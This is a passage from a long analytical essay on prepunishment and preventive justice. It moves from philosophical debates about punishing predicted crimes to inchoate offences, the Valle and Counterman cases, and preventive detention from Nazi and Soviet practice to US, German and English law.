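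The man with his finger on the trigger also knows that he has not been punished, so he is not in group 2. Groups 1 and 3 make up 40 of the remaining 80 per cent, so his chance of punishment is now 50 per cent. This is lower than 60 per cent but higher than the 40 per cent he would have faced without prepunishment, so the policy deters him a little even at the last moment.

Kaiserman then weakens his own result by noting that the state could get the same 50 per cent by sending everyone in group 2 a letter saying that it has identified them. Anyone who received no letter would draw the same conclusion as the man with the gun, and nobody would have to go to prison early. But letters could not raise the first figure from 40 to 60. Kaiserman thinks that increase could matter long before anyone picks up a gun, because it gives people a stronger reason to avoid bad company and not to nurse grudges.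 Parents and teachers would also have more reason to keep the young people in their care out of trouble.

Greene's *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* (2021) is more pessimistic. It imagines a company whose employees collect their own pay from a vault on Fridays. Every Monday, the company fires anyone it predicts will steal. An employee in the vault knows that Monday's decision has already been made and that stealing now can't change it, so the threat of being fired gives him no reason not to steal. The company will therefore fire everyone who is honest only out of fear, including people who would never have stolen if it fired thieves after the theft.

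If the company also punishes some thieves afterwards, the balance between punishing before and after the theft matters a great deal. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of would-be thieves beforehand and 10 per cent of the rest afterwards, so that it punishes 82 per cent in all. If the two rates are swapped, the total is still 82 per cent. But an employee in the vault faces a 10 per cent risk of punishment for stealing under the first arrangement and an 80 per cent risk under the second, so the second will leave far fewer people willing to steal.

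Kaiserman and Greene disagree less than it appears. The state Kaiserman describes keeps all its ordinary punishments and adds prepunishment only for people it could not otherwise reach. Even his 50 per cent figure refers only to the chance of punishment after the murder. Greene agrees that a threat of prepunishment can work earlier, and that it can, for example, give a man who fears his own temper a reason not to buy a gun, provided that the police make their prediction only after he has had the chance to decide whether to buy one.

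### Duty, remorse and foreknowledge

The fourth objection comes from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros's theory of punishment. Tadros thinks that wrongdoers have a duty to accept some harm to protect others from similar wrongs, and that the state may punish them to enforce this duty. Algy has done nothing yet, so he has no such duty. Kaiserman agrees, but thinks that others may already use Algy as if he had one. For example, if you know that a mafia enforcer will punch you tomorrow, Kaiserman thinks that you may pull him in front of you today to block somebody else's punch.

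He finds the same idea in contract law, which in many countries lets people sue as soon as it is clear that the other side will break an agreement. But Kaiserman notes that some judges treat announcing that you won't perform as a breach in itself, which weakens the comparison because the court is then responding to something that has already happened. Contract judgments are also easier to reverse than jail sentences, since a court can order money refunded but cannot restore time spent in jail.

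Fifth, punishment is supposed to bring offenders to see that they did wrong, and if Ben knows that Algy will speed, he knows that the lesson will fail. Kaiserman replies that the lesson could succeed if Algy is weak-willed. Prison and a meeting with victims of road accidents convince Algy that speeding is wrong, but he knows that one day he will be late and do it anyway. He can sincerely regret that in advance, provided he knows himself well. Lake argues that a punishment should at least make sense in principle to the person who suffers it. Dick's Anderton is accused of planning to kill a man he has never heard of, so he could not make sense of being punished for it.

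The last objection is that nobody can know what a free person will do. Kaiserman replies that people know such things all the time, for instance that a friend will check her phone today, or that Algy, who has sped on the same road every day for twenty years, will do it again tomorrow. Knowledge requires only that the possibility of error be remote. But checking a phone is easy to predict because almost everybody does it daily, while murder is harder to predict because hardly anybody commits it even once.

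The philosopher Roy Sorensen has argued that a guilty verdict is justified only if the crime helped to cause the verdict, which a future crime cannot do. Kaiserman thinks this is too strict. A court may convict a killer partly because a witness heard him announce the killing the day before. The killing did not cause that testimony, but the killer's intention caused both. A plan typed into a chatbot could be evidence of the same kind. In the murder trial, however, the court already knows that someone was killed, and the announcement only helps to show who was responsible. Before the event, prosecutors would also have to use the announcement to prove that a killing will happen.

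Kaiserman's final difficulty is that anyone able to prepunish a crime can usually prevent it. If Ben can hold Algy overnight, he can hold him for another day, and while he can still do so, he does not know that Algy will speed. Kaiserman supposes that Algy has vowed to speed whenever he is next free. Only life imprisonment or constant surveillance would stop him, and both are far out of proportion to the offence. Ben therefore decides not to stop him, and so now knows that Algy will speed. The argument is convincing for speeding but much less so for serious crimes. Police who foresaw a murder could hardly decide that it was not worth preventing and only jail the murderer temporarily beforehand.

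Kaiserman concludes that his arguments support prepunishment only where the authorities know beyond reasonable doubt that a crime will happen, cannot or will not prevent it, and know that they will be unable to punish it properly afterwards. He thinks these conditions are unlikely ever to arise in practice.

### When the arrest stops the murder

Suppose the precogs report that a man will kill his wife on Friday, and the police lock him up on Thursday, so she survives. "He will kill her on Friday" was therefore false when the police acted on it. At most, it was true that he would kill her unless somebody stopped him. Williams, in *Beyond Minority Report* (2012), reads the precogs' predictions in this conditional way, so a successful arrest doesn't prove them wrong. But the arrest also means there is no murder to punish him for. New's reasoning about balancing a wrong implied that the police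 can't both prevent a crime and prepunish it.

People who judge punishment by its results can still approve of the arrest, because the wife is alive. But Milevski admits that they might also have to approve of a very long detention to prevent a minor offence.

Smilansky, Beebee and Greene use "prepunishment" more broadly, to include punishment that prevents the predicted crime. Greene says that Precrime acts on "counterfactual murder", a murder that would have happened without the police, and compares its officers to detectives who stop a man as he walks up to his former wife's house with a gun. Both arrests are meant to prevent a murder, but the detectives have seen the man do something and have evidence of what he means to do. When Anderton's card comes up, he has neither done anything nor formed any intention. If the police catch him in time, he won't commit the murder either, so they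 can punish him only for what he would have done.

Dick's police are therefore better described as detaining people than as prepunishing them, and Kaiserman points out that the word "prepunishment" never appears in the story. Calling it detention affects what the police owe the people in the camp, though it doesn't settle whether they may hold them. Williams argues that, for someone who believes in desert, the state should compensate the detainee, who is innocent of the predicted crime, or at least disturb his life as little as possible. The police should also release him once the predicted time has passed, because he can no longer commit that crime. Spielberg's Precrime instead keeps its prisoners in a coma indefinitely.

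## Where criminal law draws the line between intending and acting

Legislators who want the police to stop a murder early can create an inchoate offence, a crime that someone commits before the intended harm occurs. Courts can then punish a person for a crime already committed, rather than for a thought or a future murder. Legislators still have to decide how much a person must do, beyond intending the harm, to commit the offence.

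### Imagining the king's death

England's Treason Act of 1351 (1352 by the modern calendar) seemed to make intention alone enough for treason. According to The National Archives' *The Treason Act*, the law was the first to define high treason and is still in force. A man committed treason when he "doth compass or imagine" the death of the king, the queen or their eldest son, where both verbs meant planning or intending. In 1440 a judge named Neuton said that a man who imagined the king's death and did nothing more would be drawn, hanged and quartered. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale thought that even when someone had killed the king, the treason was the plan, and the killing was only evidence of it.

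Hale nevertheless held that no court could try a man for this treason without an overt act, or outward deed. The Act did not clearly require one. The National Archives' *Compassing and imagining treasonous words* points out that the phrase about an open deed refers only to helping the king's enemies. But in the early seventeenth century the jurist Edward Coke applied it to every treason in the Act, and Blackstone also required an overt act for compassing.

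Lawyers disagreed about why the deed mattered. Orlando Bridgeman, who presided over the trial of Charles I's killers in 1660, said that anything showing what a man imagined was an overt act, and that words often showed it. The eighteenth-century judge Michael Foster thought an overt act had to be a means of carrying out the plan. Buying poison would count as an overt act for both men, but a diary entry recording the plan would count for Bridgeman and probably not for Foster.

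Fifteenth-century judges had already stretched the Act to cover speech. In 1402 John Sperhauk was executed as a traitor for repeating a tailor's wife's claims that Henry IV was a butcher's bastard and not the lawful king. In 1444 a jury convicted Thomas Kerver of saying that the kingdom would be £100,000 richer if Henry VI had died twenty years earlier. But it acquitted him of encouraging others to imagine the king's death, and the chief justice was not sure that the words alone amounted to treason. He ordered a new investigation, and a second jury convicted Kerver on every charge. The king pardoned him but ordered the executioner to hang him nearly to death before anyone told him of the pardon.

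Coke later rejected spoken words as overt acts in most cases because, as the legal historian Willard Hurst explains in *English Sources of the Law of Treason*, witnesses seldom agree about what someone said. He did accept a document in the accused's own handwriting. At the trial of the republican Algernon Sidney in 1683, prosecutors relied on an unpublished manuscript from his study, and Chief Justice Jeffreys declared that to write is to act. Sidney was executed, and Parliament annulled his conviction six years later. A statute of 1795, whose wording People's Collection Wales reproduces, allowed conviction only if plotters had declared their intention by "publishing any printing or writing" or by an overt act, so an unpublished manuscript alone was no longer enough.

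The US Constitution leaves compassing out of its definition of treason and requires either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act. Some British colonies did criminalize compassing. Jamaican law made it a crime for an enslaved person to compass or imagine the death of any white person. In 1823 the authorities there hanged eight enslaved people on charges that included this one, and a writer observed ten years later that nobody had even alleged an overt act.

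### One plan in five stages

Suppose Owen wants to kill Ruth, a government minister, to frighten the government into changing its policy on refugees. For months he only wishes her dead. Then he writes in his diary that he will stab her on Friday. He messages a friend about the plan, buys a kitchen knife and takes a bus to Ruth's house.

Attempt is the offence closest to the harm. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, requires a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly supports the conclusion that the person meant to commit it. The Code's examples include lying in wait, following the victim and scouting the scene. Buying an ordinary knife would probably not be enough, but carrying it to the intended victim's house probably would. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which can come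 later than a substantial step. In *R v Campbell* (1991), the police stopped a man with an imitation gun and a threatening note about a yard from a post office door. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in.

Someone can be guilty of conspiracy while still much further from the victim. Under US federal law, conspiracy usually requires an agreement to commit a crime, an intention to carry it out and an overt act by one of the conspirators. If Owen's friend agrees to drive him, buying the knife can be the overt act. They are still guilty if they later drop the plan. If the friend is only pretending to agree, some courts hold that Owen has not conspired with anyone, but he would still be guilty under the Model Penal Code.

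Owen commits solicitation by asking his friend to help with the killing, even if the friend refuses, because the crime does not require an agreement. Telling the friend about the plan without asking for anything is not solicitation, though it may be a threat.

Section 5 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006* criminalises even the earliest preparation for terrorism. A person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, is guilty if he engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. According to the Act's official notes, attempt and conspiracy left a gap, because attempt excluded mere preparation and conspiracy required an agreement. Both also required a plan for a specific offence, whereas under section 5 prosecutors need not show which attack the person had in mind. The Crown Prosecution Service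 also lists narrower offences, such as possessing an article for terrorist purposes and attending a place used for terrorist training.

If Owen lives in Britain, his plan falls under section 5 because he wants to influence the government for a political cause. Section 5 would not cover the plan if he were acting out of private hatred for Ruth.

| Offence | What it requires besides intention | Where Owen's liability begins |
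|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A substantial step, or in England an act that is more than merely preparatory | The journey, though in England perhaps only at Ruth's door |
| Conspiracy | An agreement and often an overt act | The message, if the friend agrees to help, or the purchase, if the law also requires an overt act |
| Solicitation | A request or encouragement to commit the crime | The message, if Owen asks for help |
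| Threat | A statement that Owen knows others could take as threatening violence; he need not intend to kill | The message, depending on its wording and the statute |
| Section 5 | Any conduct in preparation for terrorism | The purchase, or earlier if the diary or message helps him prepare |

None of these offences covers Owen's private wish or a diary entry that only records what he intends. An entry that listed Ruth's movements might count as preparation under section 5, because he could use it to find her.

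### Fantasy and agreement in the Valle case

An agreement can consist entirely of words, which makes conspiracy hard to tell apart from a shared fantasy. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, described to strangers on a fetish website how he would kidnap, kill and eat women he knew. His wife found the messages in 2012 and went to the federal authorities. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to kidnap, and a jury convicted him. The trial judge, Paul Gardephe, overturned the verdict, and in 2015 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld his decision by two votes to one.

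Investigators classed Valle's chats with 21 people as fantasy and his chats with three others as real. Judge Parker wrote for the majority in *United States v. Valle* that the two groups did not differ in any way that mattered. Both included photographs, prices, mentions of chloroform and claims by Valle that he had carried out surveillance. One evening he discussed kidnapping a woman in a "real" chat and, an hour later, kidnapping the same woman in a "fantasy" one. In the "real" plots, he was to kidnap one woman in Manhattan and another in Ohio on the same day that he was to lure his wife to India or Pakistan. He described a human-sized oven and a remote house that he did not own. He never learned his correspondents' real names, and the kidnapping dates passed without anyone doing anything.

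Prosecutors also pointed to what Valle had done outside the chats. He had searched the internet for ways to kidnap someone and make chloroform. He had sent a man in England a "blueprint" for abducting a former classmate in Maryland, and two weeks later he had lunch with her. Parker answered that the searches showed an interest in kidnapping, which is some evidence of intent but does not prove it. Most of the personal details in the blueprint were false, and Valle kept the woman's address from the Englishman. He also brought his wife and baby to the lunch, and he had often tried to see the classmate when he was in the area. The jury also could not know whether the Englishman was serious, and the Second Circuit requires that at least two people really agree.

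The Second Circuit's dissenting judge, Chester Straub, thought his colleagues had taken over the jury's job. When the Englishman asked whether Valle would go through with the plan, Valle said yes. Straub thought a jury could infer that Valle hid the address because he didn't yet trust his partner, and that the lunch was reconnaissance. He also called the majority's treatment of the internet searches circular. The majority had decided from the chats that Valle was fantasising, then dismissed the searches because they occurred during a fantasy.

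The digital-rights group EFF had told the court that convicting Valle for his online statements would lead to "thoughtcrime". Straub replied that the jury had convicted Valle of conspiring and had rejected his claim that he was only pretending. Straub was right that courts normally leave such questions to juries. But prosecutors had accepted that 21 sets of chats were fantasy, and they failed to explain why three very similar sets were not.

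Parker did not rule out proving a conspiracy from online messages. In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Asch, who, like Valle, said he had only been fantasising. Asch had discussed a kidnapping by phone, crossed state lines to meet an accomplice and looked at places to dump a body. The accomplice, Van Hise, was one of the three people in Valle's "real" group. The investigators may therefore have been right to worry about Van Hise, even though his chats with Valle proved nothing against Valle.

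Before Gardephe's ruling, Valle had spent 20 months in pretrial detention. He then received a 12-month sentence for looking up a woman in a police database, and the appeals court overturned that conviction too.

### A ban for thoughts in a park

Prosecutors had to prove that Valle had committed a crime, but the city of Lafayette, Indiana, restricted a man's movements without accusing him of a new crime. The man, called John Doe in court papers, had a long record of sexual offences, mostly against children, and was last convicted in 1991. In January 2000 he went to a park and watched several young people for 15 to 30 minutes while having sexual thoughts about them. He told himself to leave before he did something, and left without approaching anybody. Afterwards he called his psychologist and told his self-help group what had happened.

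An anonymous caller told Doe's former probation officer about the visit. The city then banned Doe for life from all its parks, along with a golf course, a baseball stadium and several swimming pools. He sued, and a three-judge federal appeals panel held that the ban violated his freedom of thought. The full court reheard the case and upheld the ban, eight to three.

In *Doe v. City of Lafayette* (2004), Judge Ripple wrote for the majority that the government may not punish "pure thought", but that Doe had done more than think because he had gone looking for children while having urges he might not control. Ripple noted that the city had not banned Doe from its parks for admitting to fantasies at home or in a coffee shop. Judge Ann Williams replied for the dissenters that without the thoughts, the city would have had no interest in a man standing in a park. She also considered the ban a punishment,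 because it lasted for life and the city gave him no hearing or chance of review.

*A Sex Offender May Be Banned From Parks Because of His Thoughts*, a commentary from the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, repeats the dissent's comparison of Doe to a former bank robber whom the state punishes for standing near a bank and thinking about robbing it. But Doe admitted that he had gone out "cruising", mostly to look for children. A closer comparison would be a former robber who drives around looking for unguarded banks and then goes home.

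A prosecutor would have struggled to convict either that robber or Doe of an attempt, for the same reason. The city needed much less evidence for the ban because the majority saw it as protection rather than punishment. If the ban was meant to protect, it should last only as long as the danger. Ripple answered that nothing suggested Doe's urges would fade, but a review every few years would have tested that prediction with little burden on anyone.

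The city also relied on what Doe had said about his own thoughts. The commentary warns that offenders may speak less openly in treatment if the authorities can use their disclosures against them. Doe had noticed the danger, left and asked for help, as his treatment was meant to teach him to do.

### Why a threat needs an audience

Doe's thoughts reached the city only indirectly, whereas a person who makes a threat sends the message himself. That message can do harm even if no violence follows. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a Colorado musician who never answered. One read, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." Whenever she blocked him, he opened a new account. Whalen cancelled performances, began carrying a gun and eventually left Colorado (Howe, 2023, *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*). A Colorado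 court sentenced Counterman to four and a half years in prison for stalking.

US free-speech law does not protect true threats, which are statements conveying a serious intention to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court threw out Counterman's conviction by seven votes to two and sent the case back, because the Colorado courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would see his messages as threats. The Court held that prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others could take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

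According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Counterman v. Colorado*, Justice Elena Kagan's reason was that people who fear being misunderstood may keep quiet even when they have nothing threatening to say. Requiring proof that speakers meant to threaten would have protected them further, but she thought it would let too many real threats go unpunished. LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024) notes that the Court considered recklessness blameworthy in itself, a "deliberate decision to endanger another".

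Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that the conviction could not stand but thought recklessness too low a standard for threats in general. She worried that a teenager could go to prison for sending violent song lyrics to another student. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented because a threat is just as frightening whatever the speaker had in mind. She thought the reasonable-person test already protected careless speakers, since the imagined listener must know the full context.

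Laws against threats therefore work differently from laws against attempts. Owen can be guilty of making a threat even if he never means to stab Ruth, as long as he knows his message could be read as a serious threat. If he does mean to stab her but tells nobody, he has not made a threat. These laws don't cover his diary either, because it frightens nobody while it stays in the drawer, and he can hardly be reckless about a reader he does not expect. Prosecutions over chatbot messages are harder to classify, because the user may not expect any person to read them.

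### Whether preparation offences punish thought

Critics say that laws like section 5 punish thought while claiming to punish conduct. Anybody may buy a kitchen knife, but if Owen buys one in order to kill Ruth, he faces up to life imprisonment. Only his intention distinguishes him from other customers. PBS Wisconsin's *Thought Crimes*, a philosophy lecture about Valle's case, illustrates the general problem with a picture of a woman raising her arm. Whether she is committing a crime depends on what she means to do.

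Mendlow discusses the same complaint about attempts and hate crimes. The critics know that these laws require some conduct, but they doubt that courts are condemning the conduct itself. Their clearest example is someone who tries to kill an enemy by sticking pins in a doll. The pins endanger nobody, so a long prison sentence could only be for the wish to kill. Glanville Williams accepted this description of attempts and approved of punishing them on that basis. He wrote that the law punishes the offender for his intention and requires the act only "as evidence of a firm intention".

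One defence of preparation offences is that an act shows resolve. Parker quotes another judge's view that most people with criminal fantasies probably never act on them. Owen sets himself apart from those people by buying the knife. That is a good reason for the police to take him more seriously, but it doesn't answer the complaint about punishing him, because the purchase matters only for what it reveals about his mind, as overt acts did for Bridgeman.

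Defenders can say instead that preparation creates risk. Once Owen has a knife, he is closer to killing Ruth than he was when he only wished her dead. His intention matters because it makes the knife more dangerous in his hands than in another customer's. The state can punish him for endangering Ruth, much as it punishes a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning about conspiracy, holding that an agreement to commit a crime poses a danger to the public in addition to that of the crime itself.

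This defence is convincing when someone stockpiles explosives, but much weaker when someone looks up a bus timetable, which could also be "any conduct in preparation" under section 5. Looking up a timetable adds very little risk but carries the same maximum sentence. Judges can impose a shorter sentence, but then the protection against punishing people mostly for their thoughts depends on the judge rather than on the definition of the offence.

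Preparation offences also leave people less time to change their minds. If Owen buys the knife, changes his mind and throws it into a river, he has probably not committed an attempt. Even if he had gone far enough for an attempt, the Model Penal Code would give him a defence if he abandoned it completely and voluntarily. But under section 5 he committed the offence when he bought the knife, and throwing it away is no defence.

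## Confining people for what they might do: earlier practice

None of the offences in Owen's case applies until he has said or done something. But governments have also confined people because they seemed dangerous, without charging them with a new crime. A group of Italian scholars developed a theory for this practice in the late nineteenth century.

### The Italian positivists

Cesare Lombroso, a doctor who examined the skulls and bodies of convicts, thought some people were born criminals. The lawyer Enrico Ferri put more weight on social causes, and the magistrate Raffaele Garofalo applied their ideas to sentencing. They called themselves the positive school and wanted to study crime as doctors study disease.

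The legal historian Michele Pifferi (2020) explains that their doctrine of social defence began as a complaint that judges imposed short, fixed sentences and the same offenders kept coming back. The "classical" lawyers who defended this system held that punishment should fit a person's guilt for a freely chosen act. A man too insane to be guilty therefore fell outside the criminal law, however likely he was to kill someone.

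Ferri thought that free will was an illusion. If so, it made no sense to ask how much an offender deserved to suffer, but the state still had to protect other people from him. Ferri concluded that the state could confine offenders, sane or insane, for that reason alone. In 1880 Garofalo proposed that judges assess an offender's *temibilità*, meaning how much others had to fear from him. Judges would treat the crime mainly as a symptom of the danger he posed, and would confine him for as long as he remained dangerous.

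Ferri expected most offenders to benefit, because he thought most were not very dangerous and should return to work quickly. He also hoped to prevent crime by removing its causes, through measures such as free trade and easier emigration. Garofalo was harsher and wanted to put born criminals to death.

Ferri saw a crime as only a symptom of a person's dangerousness, but he still required one before the state could impose a criminal sanction. In his view, someone who had committed no crime might be "socially dangerous", but he was a matter for the police. Only a person who had committed a crime was "criminally dangerous". The positivists also wanted the law to define each sanction and a judge to impose it. Some of Ferri's allies complained that he had again made the crime more important than the criminal. They had a point, because the theory gives no reason for a court to require a crime when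 a diary might reveal the danger just as clearly.

The classical lawyer Francesco Carrara wanted to keep prevention out of criminal law. He accepted that the police could act before anyone had done wrong, but he thought courts had to do justice, and that punishing people for the sake of public safety would turn them into instruments of society. This division protected people in court better than it protected them from the police, who could already force vagrants to live in a particular place with few of the safeguards of a trial.

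Italy never enacted the draft code that Ferri's commission produced in 1921. The fascist code of 1930 kept ordinary punishments and added security measures for people judges considered dangerous. Ferri had praised a draft of the 1930 code as fulfilling his school's ideas. Pifferi thinks this claim exaggerates the continuity, because such measures came out of forty years of international debate. Reformers in the United States had also taken part in that debate. According to Lacchè (2025), they looked to the Italians for a theory, and the Italians saw American parole and indeterminate sentences as evidence that it worked.

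### Preventive custody in Nazi Germany

The Nazi police kept the idea of the dangerous person but dropped the positivists' safeguards. The Gestapo, the political police, held suspected opponents in "protective custody". The criminal police could similarly use preventive arrest against people they expected to commit ordinary crimes. On 9 March 1937 they began arresting about 2,000 men and women they classed as professional or habitual criminals, and then sent them to concentration camps. Langhammer notes in *Die reichsweite Verhaftungsaktion vom 9. März 1937* that they had no legal basis for this.

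The interior ministry issued a circular on preventing crime that December. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Arrests without Warrant or Judicial Review* translates the version of the police guidelines that Werner Best, a senior Nazi police official, published in 1940. The most precise criteria concerned repeat offenders, such as people who lived off crime and had already served at least three sentences for it. But the police could also arrest anyone whose "antisocial behavior constitutes a public danger", and even someone with no earlier offence who had "indicated a desire or intention of committing a serious criminal act".

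The December circular defined "asocial" people broadly, according to an extract in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Preventive Fight Against Crime*. It covered anyone whose behaviour showed that they would not adapt to the community, even if that behaviour was not criminal. Its examples included beggars, tramps, "Gypsies" and prostitutes. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2022) found that police in Hamburg used preventive custody against many people for drunkenness, begging or disorderly conduct. The police had come to use a power for stopping dangerous criminals to get rid of people they considered a nuisance.

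In Nazi Germany, prisoners under preventive arrest could not appeal, see a lawyer or ask a court to review the decision, and the police alone decided how long to hold them. By the end of 1939 the camps held more than 12,000 of these prisoners. Calling the arrests preventive helped to keep judges out. *National and Regional Foundations, 1933–1945* describes how police leaders used arguments about where prevention ended and punishment began to build their own system, separate from the courts.

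In Nazi Germany, a fixed sentence from a court did not protect prisoners from being killed for what they might do. *Annihilation through Labor* (Wachsmann, 1999) describes how Hitler became obsessed with the idea that criminals would start a revolution, as he believed they had in 1918. From late 1942, the justice ministry handed over more than 20,000 prisoners to the police to be worked to death, and at least two-thirds of them died in concentration camps. The ministry agreed to transfer all Jewish, Sinti and Roma, Russian and Ukrainian prisoners without exception. Hitler justified the killings as a way to prevent an uprising, but selecting prisoners by ancestry required no judgment about what any of them would do.

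### The "socially dangerous" in the Soviet Union

The first Soviet criminal code, of 1922, was meant to protect the workers' state from crimes and from "socially dangerous elements" (translation from *First Soviet Criminal Code*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). The 1926 code replaced "crime" with "socially dangerous acts" and "punishment" with "measures of social defense". The International Commission of Jurists (1955) traced this vocabulary to Western European theories of punishment and thought it had misled foreign scholars about the nature of Soviet law. The legal scholar Ekaterina Mishina points out that a person could be considered socially dangerous because of his past activities or connections, even if he had done nothing wrong.

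In the 1930s a special board of the NKVD, the Soviet ministry that ran the police and the camps, could send people it considered socially dangerous to exile or a camp. The maximum term was five years until April 1937, when it rose to eight. From 1935 regional panels of three officials had the same power, which they used mainly against tramps and people who broke internal passport rules.

*Social disorder, mass repression, and the NKVD during the 1930s* (Shearer, 2001) attributes these campaigns partly to a shortage of police. In 1930 fewer than 13,000 officers covered the whole countryside of the Russian republic, and many local forces had one horse at most. Unable to investigate individual crimes properly, officials rounded up whole groups they thought harmful. By 1937 Soviet leaders believed they had largely solved the problem of disorder, but they feared that these groups would rebel if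 a foreign army invaded. Shearer argues that the mass repressions of 1937 and 1938 were meant to prevent such a rebellion.

*Mass Repressions*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, translates the order for one of these operations. The order divided former rich peasants, criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements" into two categories. After a three-man panel had considered each case, officials were to shoot people in the first category and imprison those in the second, mostly for eight to ten years. The order also set the number of people in each category for every region. Moscow fixed these numbers before the panels had seen any cases, so it cannot have based them on an assessment of how dangerous each person was.

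### Detention without a new crime in constitutional states

Constitutional states also detain people because of what they might do. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a law that let judges refuse bail to dangerous defendants. Prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno, the alleged boss of a New York Mafia family, with racketeering, and used wiretaps and the accounts of two witnesses to argue that he would be a danger if released. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress meant the detention to protect the public, not to punish anyone, so the ban on punishment before trial did not apply. He also relied on the law's limits. It covered only serious charges, required prosecutors to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing, and gave the defendant the right to a lawyer and an immediate appeal.

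Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, asked what would happen if a jury acquitted such a defendant. Everyone agreed that the state would have to let him go, even if it could still prove that he was dangerous. The law therefore allowed detention only because of the charge, and a charge is not supposed to count as evidence of guilt. Defenders of the law can answer that requiring a charge keeps the state from detaining people merely because it thinks they are dangerous. Marshall's point is still awkward for them, because prosecutors decide whom to charge.

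Ten years later the Court allowed detention after a sentence had ended. Leroy Hendricks had repeatedly molested children and was about to leave prison when Kansas applied to commit him under a new law on "sexually violent predators". He told the court that the only sure way to stop him from abusing children was for him to die. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the justices upheld his commitment by five to four. The state had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had a mental abnormality that made further sexual violence likely, and a court had to review his case every year.

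Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Kansas was not punishing Hendricks twice, because it used his past crimes only as evidence of his condition. This reasoning is very close to Garofalo's idea of the crime as a symptom. Justice Stephen Breyer objected that Kansas had offered Hendricks hardly any treatment during his years in prison. Breyer thought the state would have started earlier if it had wanted to cure Hendricks and not to punish him further.

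Germany has had preventive detention since November 1933, when the Nazi government introduced it for habitual offenders. A criminal court had to order it, unlike preventive arrest by the police, and West Germany kept it after the war. In 1986 a court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, to be followed by preventive detention. At the time, the law limited a first period of preventive detention to ten years. Parliament removed the limit in 1998, even for people already detained, and the courts kept M. in custody after his ten years ran out in 2001.

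In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany's extension of M.'s preventive detention violated his right to liberty and the ban on increasing a penalty after the crime. Germany argued that preventive detention was not a penalty. The judges disagreed, noting that M. was held in an ordinary prison with a few extra privileges. They did not rule out preventive detention that a court orders at the time of conviction. Germany's Constitutional Court went further in 2011, requiring the state to offer detainees therapy and keep them in conditions clearly different from those of a prison.

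England used a prison sentence for the same purpose. From 2005 judges could impose imprisonment for public protection, or IPP, on people convicted of certain violent or sexual offences who posed a significant risk of serious harm. At first judges generally had to assume that risk if the person had an earlier conviction of the same kind. The prisoner served a minimum term for the crime, sometimes under two years, and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. Many could not get a place on the courses that would have helped them show this. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that it was arbitrary to detain three of them after their minimum terms without such courses.

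Parliament abolished the sentence that year but did not release the people already serving it. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) counts 832 IPP prisoners who had never been released by 30 September 2026, down from 6,078 in June 2012. Nearly all of them have been in prison for more than thirteen years. Another 1,433 were back in prison at the end of March 2026 after an earlier release, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a letter from the prisons minister. The authorities can recall people for breaking the conditions of their release, even without a new crime. The Prison Reform Trust's *Modest but welcome progress in the long journey for IPP reform* reports that a change in the law ended the sentences of 1,742 people in November 2024, but these people were already living in the community.

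| Practice | Evidence needed | Past crime | Review | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi preventive arrest | A criminal record, "antisocial" behaviour or a stated intention | Not always | None outside the police | When the police chose |
| Soviet special board | Officials' view that the person was socially dangerous | Not required | None by a court | End of the term |
| US pretrial detention | Clear and convincing evidence of danger | A serious charge | A judge, then an appeal court | The judge's order or the end of the trial |
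| Kansas commitment | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of an abnormality that makes sexual violence likely | A charge or conviction | A court, every year | A finding that release is safe |
| German preventive detention, in M.'s time | A tendency to commit serious offences, assessed with an expert | A conviction, usually with earlier ones | A court, at least every two years | A finding that the danger has passed |
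| English IPP | A judge's finding of significant risk | A conviction | The Parole Board, after the minimum term | The Board's decision, then supervision |

A stated intention was enough by itself only under the Nazi guidelines, though Soviet officials could also have relied on one. The four constitutional systems all required at least a criminal charge. Ordinary psychiatric commitment is an important exception, because American states can commit someone who has never broken the law. His threats may be part of the evidence, but the state must also show that he is mentally ill. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence for such commitments.

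Judges and lawyers did much more to control who went into detention than to help people get out. An IPP prisoner had to show that he would be safe to release, but had little chance to do so in prison. Officials also have a reason to keep people detained, because the public will learn of the mistake if they release someone who then kills, but not if they hold someone who would have lived peacefully. The German legal scholar Jochen Bung sees indefinite detention as a threat to the law's basic function of guaranteeing people's rights.

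### Zedner's pre-crime society

The criminologist Lucia Zedner argues in *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007) that such measures are part of a wider change. Traditionally, the authorities have responded to crime as a wrong after it happened. In what she calls a pre-crime society, they treat it as a risk and try to prevent it, while companies sell security for profit. In *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism* (2009), McCulloch and Pickering find the same change in counter-terrorism, where governments increasingly combine criminal justice with national security.

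In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* (2010), Zedner applies "pre-crime" to surveillance, profiling and the extension of criminal liability, as well as to the detention of particular people. On this view, Owen's conviction for buying a knife would count as pre-crime, even though he had already committed an offence. The term is useful for describing a trend, but it can make a conviction after a trial sound too much like detention in a camp without trial.

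Zedner acknowledges that her contrast between the two societies is oversimplified. Garofalo proposed in 1880 that people be sentenced according to their future danger, so the preventive aim is not new. The sale of security is more likely to be new, since the police, courts and ministries in the older cases all belonged to the state.

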